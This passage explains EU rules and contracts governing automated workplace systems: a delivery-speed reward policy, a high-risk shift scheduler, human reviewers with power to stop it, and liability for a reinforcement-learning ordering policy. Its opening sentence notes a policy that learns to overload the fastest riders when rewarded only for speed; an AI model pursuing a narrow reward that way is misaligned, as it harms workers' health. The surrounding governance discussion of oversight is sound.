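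If the reward counts only delivery speed, the policy may learn to give too much work to the fastest riders. The directive forbids platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on platform workers with an employment relationship or endangers their health.

The third policy sets warehouse shifts. The European Commission's *Employment* examples include a scheduler at a retail or logistics company that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they decline shifts, then gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked. The Commission classifies it as high-risk, with no exemption, because it affects pay and possibly promotion. A scheduler that matched people to shifts only by availability and permits could avoid this classification, as long as it didn't change anything more basic, such as contracted hours.

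Under the high-risk rules, the employer would need a trained person who can change a shift or stop the scheduler. That person should know which data the system uses, where it tends to fail and why it ranked a worker as it did. The Platform Work Directive probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary warehouse, so its employees wouldn't have the two-week right of review that couriers have. Until December 2027, Article 22 is the main protection these rules can give them, and it applies only if no manager genuinely reviews the schedule. The duties therefore depend on the type of employer as well as on whom the decision affects.

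### Contracts and internal responsibility

If no statute requires oversight, the company's contracts determine who pays for a mistake. Suppose the shampoo policy orders 10,000 bottles instead of 1,000. The retailer normally owes the supplier for all of them unless their contract lets it cancel. The retailer's contract with the software vendor determines whether it can recover the money from the vendor.

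*Workplace AI*, by Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, recommends checking whether vendors' contracts assign responsibility clearly. It also warns that a low-risk tool can become high-risk when a company starts using it to allocate work. The contract advice is just as useful for ordering software, where a buyer could ask for access to the record of orders and inputs, notice before the vendor retrains the policy, and the right to switch to a simple rule at any time.

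A company that builds its own reinforcement-learning policy has no vendor to claim compensation from. It has to name someone who is responsible for the policy's orders and has the authority to switch it off. Otherwise, the planner on duty may be blamed for an order that nobody asked them to check.
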